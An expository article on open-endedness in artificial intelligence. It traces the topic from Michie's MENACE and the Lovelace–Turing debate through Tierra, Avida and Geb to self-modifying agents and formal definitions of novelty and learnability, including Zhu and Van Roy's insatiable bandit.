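# Open-ended artificial intelligence: can a learning system explore without limit?

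## What do programmers fix in a learning system, and what can change?

Open-endedness in artificial intelligence is a system's capacity to keep producing things that are new and worth learning from, with no fixed end point. The usual examples are biological evolution and human science, which have both produced novelties for as long as we have records of them. Roughly, this means that the system's outputs stay both novel and learnable for a given observer, the person or model that judges them. Researchers call these outputs artifacts, and they can be anything an observer can examine, such as a design, a proof, a program or a way of playing a game.

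Computers seem poorly suited to open-ended exploration because they run algorithms, which are finite lists of exact steps that take no judgment to carry out. Somebody had to write those steps, and if the programmer decided every one, it is hard to see where anything else could come from. How serious this worry is depends on what the programmer decided, which varies a good deal between systems.

### Two machines for noughts and crosses

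In 1952 A. S. Douglas, a doctoral student at Cambridge, wrote a program that played perfect noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) on the university's EDSAC computer. A program for this game needs only a few handwritten rules: complete a line if possible, otherwise block the opponent's line, otherwise take the best free square from a list. Such a program does not change with experience, so anyone who wants it to play differently has to rewrite it.

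About a decade later Donald Michie, a British researcher, built a player for the same game without telling it which moves were good. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes the machine, MENACE, which was made of 287 matchboxes. Each box shows one position that the opening player can meet, with rotations and mirror images sharing a box, and holds beads whose colours stand for the free squares. To choose a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, shakes and tilts it, and plays in the square that matches the first bead to reach the front. After a draw, the operator adds one more bead of the colour played to each box used, and after a win, three more. After a defeat, the operator removes the played bead from each box.

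The box for the empty board starts with four beads each for a corner, an edge and the centre, so each opening has a chance of 4 in 12. If the machine opens in a corner, a win raises the corner's chance to 7 in 15 and a defeat cuts it to 3 in 11. The boxes for the machine's fourth move start with only one bead of each colour, so a single defeat removes a move permanently. Michie wanted the late boxes to change fastest because a defeat is probably due mostly to the last choices before it.

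This is a small example of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards or punishments, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that were rewarded. Michie also simulated the scheme on a Pegasus 2 computer, at about a game a second. When both sides learned, they reached near-expert play after a few hundred games. When one side learned against random moves, it never became infallible. Michie blamed overly strong reinforcements, which gave the program early preferences that later play never fully removed. The program did too little exploration, which means trying options of unknown worth instead of repeating whatever has done best so far.

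MENACE's bead counts hold everything it learned. Michie set the drawings, the colour code and the size of the bonuses, and playing more games doesn't change them. Most current systems have the same division between fixed and learned parts on a much larger scale, with a neural network in place of the boxes. A neural network is a long formula built from simple units, each of which combines its inputs using adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to improve the result. A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of a text. The parameters usually stay fixed after training, which is why *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes language models as static, even though their answers vary.

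### Searching a space, and changing it

Learning is also a kind of search. Turing (1950) gives the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The search space, the set of all candidates that a system can represent and try, is the numbers in that range. The objective, the score that a system is built to raise, is whether the number fits. Counting up from 51 reaches the only answer, 81, on the thirty-first try. Turing nevertheless favoured random trials for learning, because many different behaviours would satisfy the teacher and a systematic search might first have to go through a huge number of candidates that don't work.

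The same paper draws a parallel with evolution. Turing proposed to program something like a child's mind and then educate it, trying one "child machine" after another. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. An evolutionary algorithm automates this loop by copying candidates with random changes, scoring the copies and breeding the next round from the better ones. Some searches also keep an archive of earlier results from which to make new ones, so that a result with no obvious use can still be a starting point later. The website Picbreeder worked this way, with people choosing the results. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes how its users branched from one another's creations and added to a common archive, guided by their own taste.

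A search through the whole numbers from 50 to 200 will never return a fraction, however good the method. Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that most AI is limited in the same way, because it searches within concepts, admissible solutions and a standard of success that all come from outside. They contrast this with adding a new concept that changes the search space, and they set two conditions for such an addition. The concept must shorten solutions across a family of tasks by enough in total to make up for the length of its own description, and it must let the system solve some tasks that it could not solve before within its search budget. The second condition concerns what the system can find in practice, since a system that writes computer programs may be able to express every possible solution from the start and still never find most of them in the time it has.

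Cao and Yang acknowledge that machines already do this to a limited extent. DreamCoder, a program-writing system, solves tasks, turns recurring fragments of its solutions into reusable functions, and uses the larger library on later tasks. People still supply its formal language, range of tasks and evaluator.

### A ladder of changeable parts

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on self-improving systems by the part that changes. Dividing its categories slightly more finely gives six levels.

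On the lowest rung, only the output changes. In a method called Self-Refine, a language model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it. Memory, parameters and everything on the higher rungs stay fixed, so the model is unchanged when it starts the next question. Liu and colleagues note that such self-correction sometimes makes answers worse, and that outside evidence, such as error messages from running code, is a better guide to what needs repair.

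An agent is a system that acts over many steps, often with a language model at its core. It can save notes, past conversations or useful pieces of code in a memory and consult them in later tasks. Its behaviour then changes from one task to the next, even though the model's parameters don't change after training. In the simplest designs, the procedure for deciding what to save and when to look it up also stays fixed.

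MENACE is on the third rung, learned parameters, along with most of what people call machine learning. Training changes the beads or weights, but the training tasks and the rule for updating the weights stay fixed.

A system on the fourth rung changes its own training tasks and, with them, its curriculum (the order in which it meets tasks). One example in Liu and colleagues' survey is R-Zero, which alternates between training a Challenger that sets problems and a Solver that attempts them. The learning rule for both stays fixed. The verifier, which judges whether an attempt succeeded, usually stays fixed too.

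The fifth rung is the learning rule. Michie changed this rule by hand in his simulation, so that a draw counted as a reward when the usual result had been defeat and as a punishment when it had been victory. To make such a change on its own, a system needs a meta-level procedure, the part of a system that decides how the system is changed. This procedure tries out learning rules and keeps the ones that lead to better learning, but on this rung the procedure itself stays fixed.

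On the top rung of the ladder, a system edits its own code, including the code that decides on the edits. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Hyperagents*, but they still fixed the underlying language model, the range of tasks and the scoring method. In the main experiments, they also fixed the rule for choosing which earlier version to build on. The ladder is therefore not strictly cumulative, because this system rewrites its program without changing the model's parameters, which are the third rung.

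Liu and colleagues write one step of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where X is whatever is changing, Φ is the feedback, k counts the versions, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. For MENACE, X is the bead counts, Φ is the result of a game, and I is the same at every k. On the top rung X includes at least part of I. Putting a second improver above the first does not give the same result, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because the second is then fixed and would need a third. A rising score does not reveal which case one is looking at, either. An agent can get better for many rounds under an update strategy that never changes.

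### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The worry that a machine contains only what somebody put into it is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In the notes she added, *Notes by the Translator*, she wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

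Lovelace's claim is narrower than later versions of it. She accepted that the engine's output might be new, and denied only that its orders could come from anything other than people. She expected it to produce results that nobody had worked out before, since it had to be given only the series of operations and not the answers. She thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a suitable form, and she knew that it could switch from one process to another when a specified condition arose.

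Turing's reply has several parts, some stronger than others. One is that Lovelace lacked the evidence to go further. Babbage's Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could imitate any other digital machine. If some digital machine can originate things, then the Analytical Engine could too. This argument is correct, but it leaves open whether any machine can originate things.

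Turing also answers a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise, by saying that machines surprised him "with great frequency". He argues that people wrongly assume that once they know a fact they know all its consequences. He had a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to work out from its answers what it would reply to a number not yet tried. His point is sound, but surprise is easy to produce. A stream of numbers that no observer can predict stays novel for ever, but it is not what anybody means by open-ended if the observer cannot learn anything from it.

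The part of Turing's reply that has lasted concerns learning machines, which reward and punishment would shape. He noticed that the idea sounds paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to determine how it will react whatever happens to it, which seems to leave no room for them to change. His answer is that these rules stay fixed while learning changes other rules, "of a rather less pretentious kind", which hold only for a time. In MENACE, "from the empty board, play a corner seven times in fifteen" is a temporary rule, which holds only until the next game ends and the operator changes the beads in that box again. "After a win, add three beads" is one of the permanent rules. Turing invites a comparison with the Constitution of the United States, presumably because statutes can change while it stays in place. The Constitution also sets out a procedure for its own amendment, which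 makes it close to a system on the top rung.

This answer partly agrees with Lovelace, since the programmer still sets the permanent rules. But Turing observes that the teacher of such a machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, so it is odd to say that the machine does only what somebody knew how to order it to do.

The same dispute arose again in 1960, over a checkers program that learned. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the view that nothing can come out of a machine that was not put into it. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat the person who had written them. The factors they weighed, such as the value and mobility of the pieces, were fixed, but the programs worked out new weights for them from the record of past games. Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers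 program at IBM, took Lovelace's side in the same journal. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified. The two men hardly differed about the facts. Wiener emphasized the weights, which no person chose, and Samuel emphasized the rules a person had chosen to produce them.

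### In principle and in practice

The permanent rules may limit what the lesser rules can become, which raises the question of whether a fixed program could, in principle, keep producing artifacts that are both new and learnable forever. Wiener saw no foreseeable limit to the number of levels of learning that engineers could build into a machine, but he did not prove that there is none. Experiments cannot settle the question, because they can only run for a finite time.

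The other question is whether any system has kept exploring in practice. A proof that it is possible would not answer this, because a program with endless possibilities may still get stuck early. Michie's program got stuck early even in a very small game. Turing compared an idea put into a machine to a neutron entering an atomic pile. In a pile below critical size, the disturbance dies away, but in a large enough pile it keeps growing. Turing asked whether a machine could be made "supercritical" in this sense, and admitted that he had no convincing argument that it could.

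Researchers still disagree about how much progress has been made. According to Zhang and colleagues, recent work has shown that AI systems can keep generating diverse and increasingly complex artifacts, but they add that their own experiments, on a finite set of benchmarks, do not establish unbounded improvement. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, from the same year, still describes building a credibly open-ended artificial system as an open problem.

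## Why did early artificial worlds stop producing new things?

Life on Earth has produced new forms for more than 3.5 billion years, and the basic ingredients of evolution are well known. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit their parents' traits. Researchers in artificial life, a field that tries to build systems that behave like living things, have put these ingredients into simulated worlds for decades in the hope that new forms would keep appearing. Most of these worlds soon stopped producing anything substantially new. The ingredients are apparently not enough by themselves, at least at the scale people can simulate.

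### How Tierra works

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built the best-known of these worlds, Tierra. He argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that selection by a programmer's objective, as in most evolutionary algorithms, can never be as creative as natural selection. He wanted programs that copy themselves, because those that survive and copy themselves well become common without anyone having to score them. He wrote the first program by hand rather than trying to recreate the origin of life, and aimed for something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of diversification more than 500 million years ago in which most major animal groups appeared.

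Ordinary machine code is poorly suited to evolution because almost any random change breaks a program. Ray therefore designed a virtual computer with a language that tolerates random changes better. Running the programs on a virtual computer also kept them from spreading as computer viruses. The language has only 32 instructions, and programs find places in memory by pattern instead of by numerical address. For example, a jump followed by the pattern 0001 goes to the nearest place that holds the complementary pattern, 1110.

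A run starts with one program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, in a memory with room for 60,000. The ancestor copies itself in four steps:

1. It finds the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
3. It runs a copying procedure, which moves its instructions into the block one at a time.
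4. It divides. The copy receives a virtual processor of its own, and the parent goes back to step 2.

All of Tierra's virtual processors share one real processor, so a routine called the slicer gives each program a short turn. After about 400,000 instructions have run, roughly 375 programs fill 80% of the memory, and a second routine, the reaper, begins to delete them. It deletes from the top of a queue that new programs join at the bottom. Errors move a program up the queue, so the reaper tends to delete faulty programs early and the rest when they are old. Tierra also flips bits at random, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

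Each program can write only to its own block and the one it is filling, but it can read and run any other program's code. Most of what evolved in Tierra depended on this access.

### Parasites, defences and a plateau

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. One arises when a single flipped bit turns the marker of the ancestor's copying procedure into the marker for the program's end. The mutant then calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copies only the first 45. Its offspring, the parasite, has no copying procedure but can run a neighbour's. It is shorter than its host, so it copies faster and spreads. Once hosts are scarce, most parasites have no copying procedure within range, so they make errors and die, and the hosts recover.

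Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite got around it. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the procedure keeps control and loads the hyper-parasite's address and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on copies the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of closely related programs. Among these, 61-instruction programs evolved that could copy themselves only when they lay next to similar programs. Then 27-instruction "cheaters" evolved that sat between such neighbours and captured control as it passed from one to the other.

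Ray designed none of this into the ancestor. The University of Delaware's Messenger quotes him as saying that he had no idea Tierra would produce so many types. It also reports that the smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. An observer can work out the mechanisms behind these surprises, so for a while Tierra was both novel and learnable.

In Ray's longest runs, which executed up to 2.86 billion instructions, programs received processor time in proportion to their length, so length was not a disadvantage in itself. Programs of roughly the ancestor's size dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million, programs about 400 to 800 instructions long took over. Quiet and turbulent periods alternated after that, but Ray saw no community move to a substantially larger range of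 sizes and thrive. Two communities died out shortly after their dominant programs grew longer, probably because long programs collected too many mutations to copy themselves faithfully.

A program's length is a poor guide to its complexity. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish estimated how many of a program's instructions matter, meaning that changing them alters what happens when the program meets others. Over a run of 6 billion instructions, the longest programs grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity did not increase. The ancestor scored about 70, and a 397-instruction program from the second half of the run scored about 34. *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* similarly reports that when Tierra penalizes length, evolution produces extremely simple programs, and when it does not, programs grow but fill up with junk.

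Standish repeats the usual explanation, that the programs quickly adapt to a simple environment and exhaust what it offers. A Tierran program only has to copy itself, and the other programs are the only part of its surroundings that changes in an interesting way. Standish also allows that a run of 6 billion instructions may be too short, although his measurements show no slow rise that a longer run might extend.

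### Avida and Geb

One remedy is to give the programs more to do. *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (Adami and Brown, 1994) introduced Avida, which places Tierra-like programs on a two-dimensional grid where they interact only with their neighbours. Its designers can give programs extra processor time for performing particular computations. With these rewards, complexity increased, and a 2003 Avida study showed how complex functions can evolve from simpler ones. But people chose which tasks to reward, so this was growth towards an objective, and Standish counts both Avida and Tierra among the systems that eventually stop producing anything new.

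In Alastair Channon's Geb, by contrast, selection comes more or less from the creatures themselves instead of from a score. The creatures are controlled by neural networks and live on a grid whose opposite edges join. Channon later tested whether the world's limits were holding evolution back by varying its length, which limits the population, and the number of neurons allowed per individual. His conclusion is the paper's title, *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*. If this is right, at least part of a plateau can be due to the world's limits, and a bigger computer would raise it. But researchers want faster growth. In an *Editorial Introduction* (2024) to a special issue on open-ended evolution, Channon and colleagues named a higher order of complexity growth as the most significant remaining challenge.

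### Counting what persists

Researchers needed a measure to say whether one artificial world was more inventive than another. Bedau and Packard (1992) proposed one in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, based on the idea that an innovation matters if it persists and stays in use. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) applied a simple version of this measure to both software and fossils.

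The method starts with a choice of components, such as genotypes (distinct genetic sequences) in software or families of species in the fossil record. Each component i has a counter aᵢ, which rises by one for every time step in which the component exists. Diversity, D, is the number of components present, and mean activity is their average count:

Ā = (a₁ + a₂ + … ) / D

Three genotypes that have existed for 5, 10 and 15 steps give D = 3 and Ā = 10. A third statistic, new activity, measures the rate at which new adaptations appear. It adds up only the counters that have just reached the level at which survival is unlikely to be due to chance, and divides the sum by D.

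To find that level, Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation. The shadow has the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths, but it randomly picks which individuals reproduce and which die. Genotypes in the shadow persist only by chance, so any activity in the real run beyond the shadow's is evidence of adaptation. They then sorted long-term behaviour into three classes.

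| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | every neutral shadow; Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| 2. Bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo at moderate settings |
| 3. Unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

Echo is an artificial world by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Bedau and colleagues varied its mutation rate, its interaction rate and its tax on agents' resources, and never saw class 3 dynamics. Two fossil databases, one of 7,111 families and one of 3,358 marine families, both fell into class 3 because the number of families kept growing. Total activity is diversity times mean activity, so it grows without limit if diversity does. The team suspected that no artificial system of the time was in class 3.

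The comparison is suggestive but uneven. The fossil data had no neutral shadow, because the team took a family's mere presence in the rocks as a sign that it was well adapted. More recent rocks are also better sampled, which exaggerates the growth in diversity. "Unbounded" formally describes behavior as time goes to infinity, but both the simulations and the fossil record are finite.

The larger difficulty arose when a system passed the test. Geb was the first artificial world to reach class 3, and the only one to do so under a later, stricter version of the test. Yet Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) wrote in *Open-endedness* that anyone watching such worlds could see they were still far from nature. Creatures learned to chase each other or grow faster, and little else of interest happened. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) also concluded, in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended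 Novelty*, that the few successful models raise doubts about the test. A steady supply of persistent genotypes is evidently easier to get than a steady supply of new kinds of organism. The test's counters also cannot directly detect a new kind of component that nobody thought to count.

### Four conditions and a world to test them

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, asked instead what a world must contain. They proposed four conditions, all necessary, without claiming that they are sufficient:

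1. Individuals must meet some nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and the first individual must already meet it.
2. New individuals must create new opportunities to meet the criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. The size and complexity of individuals must have no limit in principle.

On Earth, an organism meets the minimal criterion by building a working copy of itself. The paper's example of the second condition is that giraffes could not have evolved before there were trees. The list leaves out competition for a high score because any ranking risks discarding a stepping stone, an unimpressive result that would later make something else reachable.

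They built a deliberately un-Earthlike world, Chromaria, to test the list. Its creatures are coloured shapes with neural-network controllers. Each starts at the centre of a world with a colourful border, moves about, and gets one attempt to "plant" itself. The attempt succeeds if the colours it senses there are close enough to its own. Only successful planters reproduce. Their bodies stay where they are, so a creature with new colours gives differently coloured descendants a place to plant. There are no predators, and every successful planter eventually gets a turn to reproduce.

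The experiment removed only the second condition, by making creatures unable to sense one another. Planting then depended only on the original background. In two versions of the world, Soros and Stanley ran five normal and five restricted simulations, each for 50,000 reproductions. The normal populations spread out and diversified in colour, while the restricted ones stagnated. In one world, the average variance in the creatures' positions was 1,579 in the normal simulations and 625 in the restricted ones. In the other, it was 1,273 and 380.

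This weakly supports the second condition. The restriction left the creatures with few places to plant, so a narrower range of movement was almost inevitable. The variance also measures how widely behaviour spread over a run, not whether new behaviour was still appearing at its end. Soros and Stanley left the other three conditions for later experiments.

The conditions also don't settle what went wrong in Tierra. A Tierran program must copy itself to have offspring, and parasites did create openings for hyper-parasites. But Soros and Stanley warn that the second condition may be impossible to satisfy if individuals can interact only in restrictive ways. That may have been the problem in Tierra, where all the openings concerned copying.

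### From artificial life to machine learning

By 2015 open-endedness had its own workshop, at a conference in York, but it was still a specialism within artificial life. In their 2017 essay, Stanley and colleagues tried to recruit machine learning researchers, and called open-endedness a "grand challenge" on a level with AI itself. They pointed to methods such as novelty search, which selects candidates for being different instead of for being good. But they wrote that such methods still stop producing new behaviours within days, because a maze or a walking robot allows only so many interesting ones. A fully open-ended system would have to invent new problems as well as new solutions. One early attempt evolves mazes together with the robots that solve them. With enough computing power it might eventually produce mazes the size of the solar system, but Stanley and colleagues were unsure how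 open-ended even that would be.

They are optimistic because a process can be simpler than its products. Evolution made the human brain, but it may be easier to program than a brain. Standish had already raised a problem with this kind of argument. Complex observers exist only on planets where evolution produced them, so the history of life on Earth would look like steady innovation to us even if such histories are extremely rare. The biosphere proves that open-ended evolution can happen, but it is weak evidence of how easily it starts.

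In 2019 Jeff Clune, then Stanley's colleague at Uber AI Labs, developed the hope expressed in the essay into a research programme. He proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn three things that people usually design: the structure of neural networks, the rules by which they learn, and their training environments. He argued that learned components have repeatedly replaced handmade ones in machine learning, and that the same should eventually happen to the whole design of an AI system. The same laboratory's POET system, which generates obstacle courses for simulated walkers, was an early attempt at learning the environments.

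Others studied the step that Ray had skipped, the origin of self-copying. In 1989 Steen Rasmussen was already mixing machine instructions in the hope that self-copying would emerge unaided. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reported in their paper *Computational Life* that it can. Their simulation fills a memory with short random programs, then repeatedly picks two, joins them end to end, runs the result and splits it again. The programs can overwrite themselves and each other, and in many runs self-copying programs arose and took over. Tierra, however, stopped producing new things after replication was well established.

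The agenda has since moved into companies. Stanley led an open-endedness team at OpenAI from 2020, and by 2025 he led open-endedness at Lila Sciences, a firm that applies AI to scientific research. Sakana AI, in Tokyo, has set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves how AI is made. It lists a joint project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and another with the University of British Columbia on agents that rewrite their own code.

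Digital Red Queen (2026), an MIT project, returns to a setting close to Tierra's starting point. It uses Core War, an old game in which programs fight for control of a shared memory. Ray knew the game and thought its programs were unlikely to evolve, partly because random changes to their code would nearly always break them. In Digital Red Queen, a language model writes the competing programs, which presumably makes far more of the changes workable. Sakana AI reports that complex strategies emerged and that the system showed convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions. Convergence may mean that the strategies are good, but one would also expect it in a world with a limited number of good strategies.

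## What counts as open-ended, and can it be measured?

Geb passed the strictest test based on activity statistics but did little that interested the people who watched it. *A Little Taxonomy of Open-Endedness* (Song, 2022) describes a similar gap across the field between rich concepts of open-endedness and measurements that tend to be simplistic. Several recent definitions are meant to narrow this gap by including an observer, which can be a person or a program.

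### New to whom?

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something that the observer will consider new. Such a process must produce infinitely many different things, because each new thing is eventually followed by another. A system with a finite set of possible outputs therefore cannot qualify, however large the set is.

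This definition is deliberately minimal, and some very dull processes meet it. A learner that sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then to 2, then to 3 never runs out of new goals. A robot that aims at speeds closer and closer to its top speed never runs out either, although it soon stops getting noticeably faster. Sigaud and colleagues say that only a naive observer would accept these cases as open-ended. A more demanding observer could require interesting novelty or new kinds of goals. Sigaud and colleagues do not work out how to tell which novelties are interesting, and they acknowledge that their definition does not imply that the learner gets better at anything.

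### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind define "new" more precisely in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They call an artifact new to the extent that the observer fails to predict it, and interesting to the extent that earlier artifacts help the observer predict it better.

A system produces artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. After seeing the first t of them, the observer uses a statistical model to predict a later one, X_T. The loss, written ℓ(t, T), measures how bad that prediction is. E stands for the average over any randomness in the system, as if the observer could watch many identical copies of it. The system is novel if

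for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

and it is learnable if

for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In the first condition, the observer's knowledge stays fixed at time t, and for every future artifact, a later one is harder to predict. In the second, the observer predicts a given artifact better after seeing more of what led up to it. The system is open-ended for this observer if both conditions hold.

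In a hypothetical endless textbook, each chapter adds one fact and uses all the earlier ones. A reader who stops after chapter t lacks T − t of the facts in a later chapter T, so the loss is ℓ(t, T) = T − t. After chapter 3, the reader lacks 7 facts for chapter 10 and 9 for chapter 12. There is always a later chapter with a larger loss, so the book is novel. If the reader goes on to chapter 8, the loss on chapter 10 falls from 7 to 2. Every further chapter lowers it, so the book is also learnable.

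Few real textbooks would meet the definition, because a single irrelevant chapter breaks the second condition. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a looser version, in which a longer history may fail to help as long as this is unlikely. They also restate both conditions in terms of compression, replacing the loss with the number of bits the observer needs to describe an artifact, given everything seen so far. They conjecture that the loss and compression versions are equivalent under suitable assumptions.

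The definition deals with the problem raised by Turing's unpredictable program, that outputs can be endlessly surprising yet teach an observer nothing. On a television that shows only noise, each pixel is black or white at random. An observer may need a while to learn that the two colours are equally likely. After that, the best forecast for any pixel is 50/50. The individual pixels remain unpredictable, but the thousandth frame is no harder to predict than the tenth, so the noise does not count as novel under the definition.

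Suppose a remote control periodically switches the television to a random channel, which can show anything. Each switch may bring a surprise, but the channels are unrelated, so hours of watching do not help the observer predict what the next one will show, and learnability fails. The counting learner is not open-ended either, at least for an observer who has worked out the rule, because that observer predicts every later number perfectly and the loss never rises above zero.

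### How the verdict depends on the observer

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn anything from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them. An aerospace engineering student finds them both new and learnable, so the system is open-ended only for the student.

The choice of loss matters as much as the choice of observer, since it determines which features of an artifact count. For example, a research student who follows another laboratory's papers will try to predict the methods and ignore the font. The observer may choose any loss, but must fix it without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could discard the system's artifacts, invent more interesting ones and call the system open-ended because of those.

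AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, is a more realistic example. It learned largely through self-play, in which a program plays against versions of itself. As it learned, it developed new ways of playing that surprised human experts, but the experts could improve by studying them. An oracle that already knew perfect play would never be surprised. An average player would be surprised earlier than an expert, but would eventually be unable to learn from its moves. The example also shows that an open-ended system may leave large parts of its search space unexplored. Other researchers found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo.

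Observers also differ in how long they watch. Hughes and colleagues call a system infinitely open-ended if both conditions hold over any length of time, and finitely open-ended if they hold only up to some horizon τ. They put the horizon at about one month for AdA, an agent that trains on a vast set of generated tasks. Sometimes the observer's memory sets the limit. A person who reads Wikipedia in a sensible order will keep meeting new things that earlier articles help to explain, until they can no longer remember enough of those articles. For example, a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the article on the chain rule.

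A system can meet the definition over an infinite horizon and still produce very little that is new, because the definition sets no minimum pace. Suppose the first chapter of the endless textbook adds half a fact, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. The whole book then adds up to a single fact, but the loss, 2⁻ᵗ − 2⁻ᵀ, still rises with T and falls with t, so both conditions hold forever.

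### New without being better

*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) raises a different objection, that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable strategies without acquiring any information that improves its performance. For example, a chess player who kept finding new, learnable ways to lose would meet both criteria.

How much this objection matters depends on what "open-ended" is meant to cover. Biological evolution has no score to raise, so a definition that required one would exclude the standard example of open-endedness. But people who want an open-ended AI system usually want its abilities to grow, and for them the objection is serious.

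Zhu and Van Roy's alternative applies to bandits, a simple kind of learning problem named after slot machines. In each round an agent picks one of several options and receives a reward, usually with some noise. It does not know in advance how good the options are. Let θ stand for these unknown facts and A for the agent's choice. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is

B_ρ = the smallest possible I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A whose expected reward is at least ρ.

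I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts and the choice, which is how much one reveals about the other. Roughly, the bit-equivalent is the least an agent has to know about its environment to earn an average reward of ρ. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. An agent that knows nothing earns 0.5 on average, so the bit-equivalent of 0.5 is zero. To earn 1 every time, the agent must know which button is which, which takes one bit. An average of 0.75 takes only about 0.19 bits, because an agent can reach it with a hint that is right three times out of four.

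On this definition, an environment is open-ended if some agent can make its average bit-equivalent over the first T rounds grow at least in proportion to T. The agent has to keep finding information at a steady rate, and that information has to be necessary for earning higher rewards. This excludes an agent that learns more and more about things that don't affect its score.

Most of the bandits that theorists usually study are not open-ended. With 8 options, naming the best one takes at most 3 bits, since 2³ = 8, so no reward level can have a bit-equivalent above 3. This limit holds even when an agent learns much more than 3 bits. If the options give exact decimal rewards without noise, a single try reveals a number with infinitely many digits, but the agent can still only use it to choose among 8 options.

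An infinite number of options does not help if their values are independent and drawn from the same distribution. The agent then has no way to tell untried options apart, and after T rounds it has tried at most T options. Its knowledge amounts to which of these is best, which takes at most log₂ T bits. This limit is about 10 bits after a thousand rounds and 20 after a million, and it rises by only one bit each time the number of rounds doubles.

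### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment, the insatiable linear bandit, to show that their definition can be met. It is like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. In each round, the agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values plus noise, so it has to work out each switch's value from the totals.

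Turning on an unknown switch yields −1 on average. Only about 16% of switches have a positive value, but an agent that has learned a switch's value can leave it off when the value is negative. The expected gain from a learned switch is the average value with negative values counted as zero, which is φ(1) − Φ(−1) ≈ 0.242 − 0.159 ≈ 0.083, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. An agent that has learned 100 switches can expect about 8.3 per round, and there are always more switches to learn.

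Zhu and Van Roy also prove that every unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats of information, or about 2.9 bits. An agent whose reward per round grows steadily must therefore use steadily more information, as the definition requires.

Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandits, fails here. In each round it draws one random guess at all the hidden values, based on what it has learned so far, and then acts as if the guess were true. This works well in an ordinary bandit because it leads the method to try options that might be good. In the endless row, about 16% of the untried switches come out positive in any guess, so the method would have to turn on infinitely many switches, which the rules don't allow. If it is limited to the first M switches, it still turns on about 16% of the untried ones among them, and each of these loses 1 on average. With 1,000 untried switches, the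 expected loss is about 159 per round, and it grows without limit as M does. A small fixed M avoids these losses but caps the bit-equivalent at M bits.

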